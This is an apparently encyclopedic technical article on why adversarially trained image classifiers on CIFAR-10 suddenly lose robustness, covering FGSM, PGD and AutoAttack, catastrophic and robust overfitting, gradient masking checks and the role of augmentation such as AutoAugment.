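# Sudden loss of adversarial robustness in image classifiers: causes, diagnosis and the role of AutoAugment

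## Background: adversarial training, attacks and image augmentation

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers do well on ordinary photographs but badly on photographs whose pixels someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The standard remedy, adversarial training, makes a network partially resistant to such alterations. Researchers call this resistance adversarial robustness. In some training runs, a network loses nearly all of its robustness within a few hundred steps, while its accuracy on unaltered images holds steady or even rises.

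The possible causes of a sudden loss of robustness include the attack that generates the training images, the images themselves, the random edits (augmentation) that the training code applies to them, and the training settings. AutoAugment, one augmentation recipe, is a useful test case because published trials of it in adversarial training have had conflicting results. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, each a 32×32-pixel colour photograph from one of ten classes.

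### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberately chosen change that causes a classifier to mislabel it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the term relative to an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. An altered version z is an adversarial example if the classifier's highest score at z belongs to a class other than c, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

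The number ε is the perturbation budget, and distance is the largest change to any single colour value. Images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets an attack change each value by at most eight levels. The attack may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) at once.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how small changes add up in a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average magnitude m and every input moves by ε in the direction that increases the output, the output rises by εmn. This total grows with the number of pixels, which is why a small budget per pixel can do so much damage.

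Researchers measure a network's resistance to a specific attack as robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under that attack. Accuracy on unaltered images is called clean accuracy.

### Adversarial training as a minimum of a maximum

Adversarial training means training the network on adversarial examples, generated afresh against its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, mixing altered and unaltered images, and the network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses:

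$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

In the formula, L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction for an image gets worse. The image is x, its correct label is y, and δ is a perturbation whose largest entry may not exceed ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause, and 𝔼 is the average over images and labels drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to minimize this average worst-case loss.

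Finding the exact inner maximum is intractable (NP-hard) for neural networks, so the training code runs an attack instead, and the weights adapt to the perturbations that attack finds. If the weights change so that the attack no longer finds harmful perturbations, the measured loss can stay low while the true worst-case loss rises. Catastrophic overfitting, the best-known kind of sudden collapse, fits this description. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that nothing about the training objective deteriorates when it happens.

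### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the cheapest attack in common use. It computes

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, according to its sign.

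With a budget of 8 levels, FGSM moves a pixel value of 100 to 108 if the gradient at that pixel is positive and to 92 if it is negative. A gradient of 0.001 moves the pixel as far as a gradient of 10. The code then clips any value outside the valid range, so a pixel at 250 would stop at 255 instead of reaching 258.

FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that it is guaranteed to find the best perturbation only if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region. Where the loss curves sharply, the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the loss after pixel values change by eight levels.

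Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduces this problem by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The altered image after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget. Suppose the pixel with original value 100 starts at 103 and each step is 2 levels. Three positive gradients take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient at the new image is negative, the fourth step brings the pixel back to 106. FGSM cannot make that correction because it computes only one gradient.

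The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps the attack takes. Tests often use more steps than training does and repeat the attack from several random starting points.

A popular compromise keeps the single step but adds a random start. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) adds random noise within the budget, takes one step of 10 levels for a budget of 8, and clips the result to within 8 levels of the original. Suppose the step raises the value of a pixel that starts at 100. With noise of −5, the pixel goes to 95 and then to 105. With noise of +3, it goes to 103 and then to 113, which is clipped to 108.

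One-step attacks are attractive for adversarial training because they require less computation than multi-step attacks. Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to obtain the gradient for the pixels, and updating the weights takes a further backward pass. Wong and colleagues estimate that one pass through the data (an epoch) with FGSM takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training, and that training with N-step PGD takes roughly N times as much as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, with the same methods for speeding up the computation, their FGSM run took about 12 minutes and reached 46.06% robust accuracy, while training with PGD-7 took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%.

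### AutoAttack

Testing with a weak attack overstates robustness. Even PGD can fail, which Croce and Hein attribute to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network puts almost all its confidence in the correct class, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a network look robust when it isn't.

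Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a fixed test that needs no tuning for each new network. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, compares the network's class scores in a way that does not depend on their overall scale. It steers the image towards nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
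- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network per image.

The first three of AutoAttack's four attacks run for 100 iterations each time. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds, so one weak attack does little harm to the evaluation. Results can differ greatly between attacks, and one published CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack but 0% under the second. Across 49 published networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases.

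### How augmentation changes the training images

Augmentation randomly edits each training image, usually leaving its subject recognisable, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same pixels twice. Five common methods can each be described in a line or two.

- A horizontal flip mirrors the image, usually with a probability of one half.
- A padded crop adds a border, typically four pixels wide on CIFAR-10, and cuts out a random window of the original size.
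- Cutout blanks a square at a random position; in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017), letting the square overlap the edge of the image proved important for good results.
- Mixup, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blends two images as λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with a random λ between 0 and 1, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label by area, so that a dog with a cat over 40% of the picture counts as 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat.

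AutoAugment is a longer recipe found by automated search. In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) built each candidate policy from five sub-policies. Each sub-policy is an ordered pair of operations, and each operation has its own probability and, where it applies, a strength. A controller network proposed about 15,000 policies per dataset. For each policy, the researchers trained a small classifier, using 4,000 images for CIFAR-10, and fed its accuracy on held-out images back to the controller. They then combined the five best policies into one list of 25 sub-policies. The search did not select for robustness because it scored policies by accuracy on ordinary images.

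During training, the code picks one of the 25 sub-policies at random for each image. One sub-policy rotates the image with probability 0.7 and then shifts it sideways with probability 0.3, so it leaves the image unchanged with probability (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21.

The original CIFAR-10 recipe also has a fixed sequence, with a flip and a padded crop before the policy and Cutout after it. In later experiments, AutoAugment sometimes refers to the whole sequence and sometimes to the policy alone, which matters when their results conflict.

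*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) drops the search used in AutoAugment. It draws N operations from a list of 14, each with equal probability, and applies them all at the same strength M, normally on a scale from 0 to 10, so users choose only N and M. Combinations of RandAugment with Mixup and CutMix count as heavy augmentation because they change the training images strongly.

Five operations matter for the robustness experiments. The table shows how each one changes a pixel value of 100 and the share of images to which AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy applies it. The shares are calculated from the published probabilities.

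| Operation | What it does | A value of 100 | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | Replaces each value v with 255 − v | Becomes 155 | 0.8% |
| Posterize | Keeps only the leading 4 to 8 bits of each value | Becomes 96 at 4 bits | 1.2% |
| Solarize | Inverts only the values above a threshold | Stays 100 if the threshold is 128, while 200 becomes 55 | 7.6% |
| Color | Fades the image towards black and white, or exaggerates its colours | Depends on the pixel's other two colour values | 11.6% |
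| Translate | Shifts the whole image sideways or up and down | Moves to another position | 14.3% |

The two methods can therefore apply the same operation at very different rates. With N = 2, RandAugment applies Posterize to about 14% of images, more than ten times the share under AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy.

### Augmenting before or after the attack

Adversarial training normally augments images before attacking them. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives a general procedure that augments the data, computes a perturbation for each augmented image, and then updates the weights. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes the same convention, in which the attack starts from the transformed image. The perturbation budget is therefore measured from that image. If Invert changes a pixel from 100 to 155, the attack may set it anywhere from 147 to 163,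 and the 55-level change from Invert uses none of the budget.

Augmenting an image after the attack weakens the attack, because a perturbation depends on exact values at exact positions. A crop shifts the perturbation, Cutout erases part of it, and CutMix pastes part of another image over it. Posterize can remove it by rounding pixel values down. If an attack raises a pixel from 100 to 108, posterising the image to 4 bits turns both values into 96, and the change disappears. A change from 100 to 92 would grow, since 92 becomes 80. The network then trains on images that are easier than the worst case the attack had found.

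The same difficulty arises when researchers try to save time by reusing perturbations from one epoch in the next, since each epoch crops and flips the images differently. The method in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) undoes the transformation on each perturbation before storing it, so that the perturbation still fits the image in the next epoch.

### Three settings of the training run

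Batch normalisation is a network layer that rescales internal signals to a standard mean and spread. It uses statistics from the current batch of images during training and stored running averages during testing.

The learning-rate schedule sets how far the weights move at each training step. A common schedule divides the rate by ten about two-thirds of the way through training, and robust overfitting often begins soon after that drop. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes robust overfitting as a gradual decline in performance on test data late in training.

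Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights, θ′, for testing and updates it at every step by the rule θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) set τ to 0.999 in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. With this value, the weights from before a sudden change still make up about 74% of the average after 300 more steps, so the averaged network can lag well behind the one being trained.

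## How a collapse is recognised: training records and stronger attacks

Researchers who train robust networks usually test them after every epoch, both with the attack used for training and with a stronger one. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines this kind of collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, as a sudden rise in accuracy under the training attack together with a sudden fall under a stronger attack, on both training and test images. The network has overfitted to the weaker attack rather than to the training images.

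When a network trained with FGSM collapses, its FGSM accuracy jumps while its PGD accuracy drops to nearly zero. Clean accuracy often rises too, so a researcher who recorded only clean and FGSM accuracy would think the network had improved.

### Recorded collapses

Four studies used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, yet their training runs collapsed at very different times. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer network common in this field, with plain FGSM. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared plain FGSM with the random-start version. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) studied the random-start version on PreActResNet-18. For *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan retrained a similar network, ResNet-18, with plain FGSM.

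| Source | Training attack | Planned epochs | When PGD accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | FGSM | 200 | Around epoch 13 |
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | One-step DeepFool | 200 | Slowly, from about epoch 36 to epoch 65 |
| Xie and colleagues | FGSM | 200 | Around epoch 30 |
| Xie and colleagues | FGSM with a random start | 200 | Around epoch 180 |
| Li and colleagues | FGSM with a random start | 30 | Around epoch 26 in one run, briefly in another |
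| Li and colleagues | FGSM with a random start | 100 | By epoch 70 in all 25 runs |
| Pan | FGSM | 100 | Epochs 19 to 21 in three runs |

In one of Pan's runs, PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 25 batches, the fall took only 75 batches. Over the 100 batches around a fall, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

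Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also tested their network within epochs. They reloaded it from epoch 12 and trained it for four more epochs of 196 batches each. It stayed robust for the first 140 batches. Over the next 252 batches, PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero, while accuracy rose under FGSM perturbations of every length they tried. After that, short FGSM perturbations became more damaging than long ones. The most damaging had about 20% of the full length, a change of 1.6 levels per colour value at this budget.

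The network rarely recovers by itself because the full FGSM step jumps over the region where the network makes mistakes and lands where its answer is correct again. Training then continues on images that the network already classifies well, which do nothing to restore its robustness.

One-step DeepFool fails differently from FGSM. DeepFool estimates how far an image is from the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, and moves the image just past it, so its perturbations vary in length from image to image, while FGSM's do not. After the collapse, long perturbations still did more damage than short ones, but the attack had begun to produce perturbations too short to cause errors. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that this shrinkage also explains why the collapse took about 29 epochs. The two attacks' different faults produced much the same pattern in the training log, but at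 different speeds.

Testing once per epoch can miss a collapse. Li and colleagues compared two 30-epoch runs, one that ended robust and one that failed around epoch 26. The successful run showed no collapse on the per-epoch chart. They then tested both networks every 10 batches during the last five epochs and found that the successful one had also suddenly lost its robustness, but had regained it within a few batches.

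### A numerical criterion

"Sudden" and "near zero" leave room for disagreement about borderline runs. Pan uses a definition that anyone can apply to a saved log. A run counts as catastrophic overfitting if, on held-out validation images:

- PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch;
- PGD-10 accuracy then stays below 10% for the next three epochs;
- FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

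The 30-point condition excludes gradual declines, the three-epoch condition excludes collapses from which the network quickly recovers, and the FGSM condition excludes runs in which the network simply stops classifying images correctly. Pan's fall from 45% to 0.5%, a drop of 44.5 points, meets the first condition.

The criterion is strict, so some real losses of robustness fall outside it. A network whose PGD-10 accuracy never exceeds 30% cannot lose more than 30 points, even if it collapses completely. The DeepFool run might not qualify either, because a fall from 45% to zero spread evenly over 29 epochs would be less than two points per epoch. The brief collapses that Li and colleagues found would fail the second condition.

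Waiting three epochs to confirm a collapse is also too slow for anyone who wants to save the run. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a poor alarm, because Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs. The drop in PGD-10 accuracy from its best earlier value worked better. It never exceeded 6.5 points across 600 epochs of healthy training, but reached at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse. Pan set the alarm at 8 points. These figures come from one family of training runs, so other methods may need a different threshold.

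Validation tests can also miss a collapse completely. One of Pan's collapsed networks still had 59.2% PGD-10 accuracy on the 1,000 validation images at the end of training. On the test images, it had 92.6% clean accuracy, 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Runs of the same method that stayed robust had about 55% under PGD-50 and 50.7% under AutoAttack.

### Robust overfitting is a gradual decline

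Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) coined the term "robust overfitting" in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10 they trained a wide residual network with PGD-10 for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first cut and then declined, even though the robust loss on training images kept falling.

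They found the same decline on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (100 classes instead of ten) and ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection). The table shows their error rates converted to robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
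| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points over roughly half the run, and at the end the network still classified almost half of its test images correctly under attack. Its clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%, so rising clean accuracy cannot distinguish a collapse from a gradual decline.

Testing the network on its own training images can distinguish a collapse from robust overfitting. After a collapse, a strong attack succeeds on both training and test images. In robust overfitting, the network stays robust on the training images and loses robustness only on new ones. Rice and colleagues point out that robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, whereas a collapse becomes visible only under a stronger attack.

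A single training method can produce either outcome. When Rice and colleagues used random-start FGSM with a step of 10 levels and their long schedule, the network eventually collapsed. With a step of 7 levels it did not collapse, but its robust accuracy still declined from 46.3% to 40.2%. The two problems may be related, since *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* attributes both to networks forgetting features that several classes share, although the forgetting is almost complete in a collapse.

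Keeping the weights from the best epoch remedies robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues chose that epoch using 1,000 held-out images and got 53.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, compared with 53.3% for the best epoch in hindsight. When they tried augmentation, robust accuracy peaked at 53.3% and ended at 51.2% with Cutout, and peaked at 53.7% and ended at 50.9% with Mixup. Neither augmentation caused a collapse in these PGD-10 runs or gave a better final network than stopping early.

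A large gap between the best and final results can also be mostly noise. When Rice and colleagues added unlabelled images to the training data, robust accuracy peaked at 59.8% but averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. They attribute most of that gap to fluctuation between epochs. Comparing one good epoch with one bad one would have made this fluctuation look like a decline.

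### Failed training

In a failed run, robust accuracy never reaches a useful level, so it cannot collapse. The network's final scores can still closely resemble those of a collapsed network.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 without adversarial training had 97.5% clean accuracy, 43.0% under FGSM, and 0% under both PGD-25 and AutoAttack. A collapsed FGSM-trained network had 78.0% clean accuracy, 73.0% under FGSM, and 0% under both stronger attacks. Every PGD and FGSM score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, but the 0% scores leave little doubt that neither network was robust to the stronger attacks.

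The ordinary network's PGD accuracy would meet Pan's second condition, and its FGSM accuracy would meet the third. Only the earlier part of a training log can show whether a network was once robust, so if someone publishes a finished network with 0% robust accuracy and no training record, readers cannot tell a collapse from failed training.

### Gradient masking

FGSM accuracy can rise as robustness disappears because of gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations still exist but the gradient no longer points towards them. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found that in masked networks the loss rises steeply close to the image and then quickly falls. This fits Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that short FGSM perturbations do more damage than full-length ones.

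Gradient masking was a known problem before catastrophic overfitting was named. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of the nine published defences they examined relied on it. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Those defences had components that masked gradients, such as image processing with no usable gradient or added randomness. In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to mask its gradients during training, without any such component.

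Researchers get an inflated robustness score when they test a masked network with an attack that the masking defeats, so a collapsed network can score very well. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under PGD-3, with steps of 2 levels, rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. A training log that recorded only PGD-3 accuracy would have shown an improvement.

### Tests that expose masking

Comparing a network's FGSM and PGD losses during training is a check that takes little compute. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and measured its average loss under both attacks. After 4,000 training steps, the two losses were close at a budget of 8/255. After 60,000 steps, the PGD loss was much higher, so FGSM was no longer finding the harmful perturbations. In a network trained with PGD, the losses stayed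 close throughout. Xie and colleagues saw the FGSM loss drop and the PGD loss rise sharply at the moment of collapse.

Vivek and Babu also varied the FGSM step size. The loss rose steadily with step size in the PGD-trained network but not in the FGSM-trained one. Accuracy can reveal the same fault. One network that Gomes trained with FGSM at 16/255 had 71.0% accuracy on clean images, 77.0% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% under FGSM at 16/255. Accuracy should never rise with a larger perturbation budget, because the attacker can still use any smaller perturbation.

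More attack steps give PGD a better chance of getting around misleading gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing, recommends doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack used too few steps. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the guide estimates that attacks with gradient access generally need up to 100 or 1,000 steps.

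PGD can also get stuck near one starting point but succeed from another, so researchers restart it several times from different points and count an image as robust only if every attempt fails. The guide suggests at least ten starting points. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says repeated random starts can increase attack success by 10% or more.

Gradient-free attacks avoid the masked gradients. Besides Square Attack, researchers use SPSA, which uses the network's outputs on slightly altered copies of an image to estimate how to change it. These attacks have less information than PGD and should normally do worse, so if they do better, the gradients are probably misleading. On Gomes's collapsed network, accuracy was 73% under FGSM but 2% under SPSA.

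Changing the attack's loss function can matter even more. The original paper on one CIFAR-10 network reported 68.7% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 71.4% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 66.9% under Square Attack, so both tests seemed to support the reported figure. Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio loss reduced robust accuracy to 37.5%. Vanishing gradients can also stall PGD, and rescaling the class scores can fix this. When Croce and Hein divided another network's class scores by a constant, which leaves every classification unchanged, PGD became much more effective.

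AutoAttack combines several of these checks, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. It takes far more computation than a short PGD attack, so researchers often use the two for different purposes. Pan, for example, ran PGD-10 after every epoch and AutoAttack on the finished networks.

These tests can prove that a network is weak, but they cannot prove that it is robust. Robust accuracy under any attack is an upper limit, because a better attack might break more images. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

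- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Gradient-free attacks do better than attacks that use gradients.
- Attacks fail on some images even with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

Some later papers treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a counterexample that adds random noise inside the network. This defence showed none of the signs, yet an attack that averaged the gradient over many noise samples removed most of its apparent benefit.

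Passing a varied set of tests is still useful evidence against masking. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) applied several such tests to networks trained with strong augmentation. A thousand random restarts lowered accuracy only slightly, AutoAttack gave results similar to those of a purely gradient-based attack, and the loss changed smoothly around the images. Masking is therefore unlikely to explain those networks' scores.

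### Four invented examples

The scores in this table are invented. They show how a reader might classify four CIFAR-10 runs, all with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column is needed because the final scores alone are not enough to tell all four apart.

| Invented run | Clean | FGSM | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | PGD-50 accuracy earlier in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 88% | 0.3% | 0% | 46%, then below 1% from the next epoch onwards |
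| B | 86% | 54% | 45% | 42% | 53% at epoch 105, then a slow fall over 80 epochs |
| C | 92% | 35% | 0.5% | 0% | Never above 2% |
| D | 88% | 70% | 66% | 37% | Between 64% and 67% for the last 50 epochs |

Run A collapsed. Its PGD-50 accuracy fell by more than 45 points in one epoch and did not recover, while its FGSM accuracy stayed high. FGSM accuracy is higher than clean accuracy, so the FGSM perturbations are making some images easier to classify. Pan's criterion uses PGD-10, so applying it strictly would also require the PGD-10 accuracy.

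Run B declined gradually, losing eight points over 80 epochs. Its AutoAttack and PGD-50 scores roughly agree. The three-point gap between them is unremarkable, since four robust networks that Pan trained had gaps of about four points. To confirm robust overfitting, a researcher would check that robust accuracy on the training images had continued to rise.

Training failed in run C. The model's PGD-50 and AutoAttack scores are almost identical to run A's, but it was never robust. Its 35% accuracy under FGSM is not evidence of partial success, because Gomes's ordinary network reached 43% without any adversarial training.

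Run D has an inflated score. Its PGD-50 record looks normal, but AutoAttack breaks another 29% of the test images. The network has some real robustness, at most 37%. A useful next step is to check which of AutoAttack's four attacks caused the drop. Robustness could also have declined during training without affecting the steady PGD-50 curve. To find out, a researcher would have to run AutoAttack on weights saved at earlier epochs.

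### What a log cannot show about the cause

A log can show when the training attack stopped working, but not why. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli use pictures of the decision boundary to explain how FGSM fails after a collapse and why the network stays collapsed, but they say that the cause of the collapse needs more study. Five years later, in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote that the field still lacked a systematic explanation, and proposed one.

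The timing of a collapse is also weak evidence of its cause. If a network collapses soon after a learning-rate cut, the cut may have triggered the collapse, or the network may have been about to collapse anyway. Li and colleagues' 25 runs differed only in their random seeds but collapsed at different epochs, some before the learning-rate cut at epoch 50 and some after it.

The same problem affects comparisons between recipes. If a run with AutoAugment collapses and a run without it does not, the augmentation may be responsible, but two runs with identical settings could also have ended differently. Pan ran one method four times on CIFAR-10 without his safeguard, changing only the seed, and two of the runs collapsed.

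Pan found that adding tests between batches changed the sequence of random numbers used in training, and therefore which seeds collapsed. A collapse may therefore disappear when a researcher repeats the run with extra measurements.

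## Experiments that change the attack used in training

Chance can decide whether a single run collapses, but the training attack has such a large effect that it is easier to test than most ingredients of training. In experiments that changed only where the attack starts or how far it moves, and repeated each setting with several seeds, average robust accuracy ranged from 0% to 46%.

### Starting point and step size

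Wong and colleagues, who named catastrophic overfitting, trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested the models using PGD-50 with ten restarts, and the results below are averages over three seeds. Step sizes are in units of 1/255.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
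| The same, stopped early | 8 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 16 | 70.93% | 40.38% |

A random start prevented the collapse at a step size of 8. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked almost as well, even though the attack had computed that perturbation for different images. Wong and colleagues concluded that the important thing was to start somewhere other than the original image.

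A step of 16 levels brought the collapse back. Adding 16 to any starting value between −8 and 8 gives at least 8, which the code clips to 8. For example, a start of −5 goes to 11 and a start of +3 goes to 19, and both end at 8. The random start therefore affects the final perturbation only by changing where the code computes the gradient.

In tests of step sizes from 1 to 16 levels, robust accuracy rose with step size up to 10 and was zero above 11. The effect is reliable enough that *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) used a 14-level step to cause a collapse on purpose.

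Wong and colleagues implemented early stopping by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and ending the run when accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped. This preserved most of the robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 14 to 15 points. Judging by the training times, the run with 8-level steps stopped about two-thirds of the way through.

One-step training can produce real robustness as well as gradient masking. Wong and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and checked them with an exact verification method, which proves that no permitted perturbation changes the network's answer. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method certified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

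### Diversity or length

Wong and colleagues suspected that plain FGSM fails because its examples are too alike. FGSM changes almost every colour value by exactly +8 or −8, so the network rarely trains on changes in between. Consistent with this, PGD perturbations contained more of these intermediate values when the attacked network had collapsed than when it was robust.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation. They trained with PGD-10 but set every value of the finished perturbation to +8 or −8, so the examples were no more varied than those of FGSM. Over five seeds, these networks averaged 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 and 0% for FGSM. Training only on these extreme values is therefore harmless if the attack chooses the signs well.

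They proposed that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. For a budget ε, a step size α and an image with d colour values, the typical (root mean square) change per value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2}{d}}=\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}$$

With ε = 8 and α = 10, this gives √(21.3 + 50 − 20.8), or about 7.1 levels, whereas plain FGSM changes each value by 8. With α = 16 the formula also gives 8, so the step size that brought back the collapse also made the perturbation as long as plain FGSM's.

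If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a 7-level step should work as well as FGSM with a random start. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% robust accuracy, close to the 45.60% reached with a random start and well above the 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full 8-level step.

Both changes help, but neither eliminates the problem. A random start raised the largest perturbation budget at which training succeeded from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%.

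### How a one-step attack becomes useless

The linear approximation behind FGSM is

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta$$

The leading error in this approximation grows with the square of the perturbation's length, which is why shorter steps are safer. When the error is large, the full step may land somewhere harmless, as an invented example shows. Suppose that moving an image t levels in the FGSM direction gives the loss

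$$L(t)=0.2+\frac{t(8-t)}{4}$$

1. At the original image, t = 0 and the loss is 0.2, which corresponds to 82% confidence in the correct class. The loss is rising, so FGSM takes its full step to t = 8.
2. At t = 8 the loss is 0.2 again. The network classifies the attacked image as confidently as the original.
3. The weight update depends on the loss at t = 8. That loss is already low, so the update does little to change the network.
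4. PGD with 2-level steps reaches t = 2, where the loss is 3.2, and then t = 4, where it is 4.2 and the network's confidence in the correct class is only 1.5%. The slope there is zero, so PGD stops at the worst point.

A robust network would have a low loss everywhere from 0 to 8. Both networks would have the same training loss under FGSM, so minimizing that loss does not favor the robust one.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far real networks depart from a straight line with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

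$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is random noise within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the gradient points the same way at the original and noisy images, and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular.

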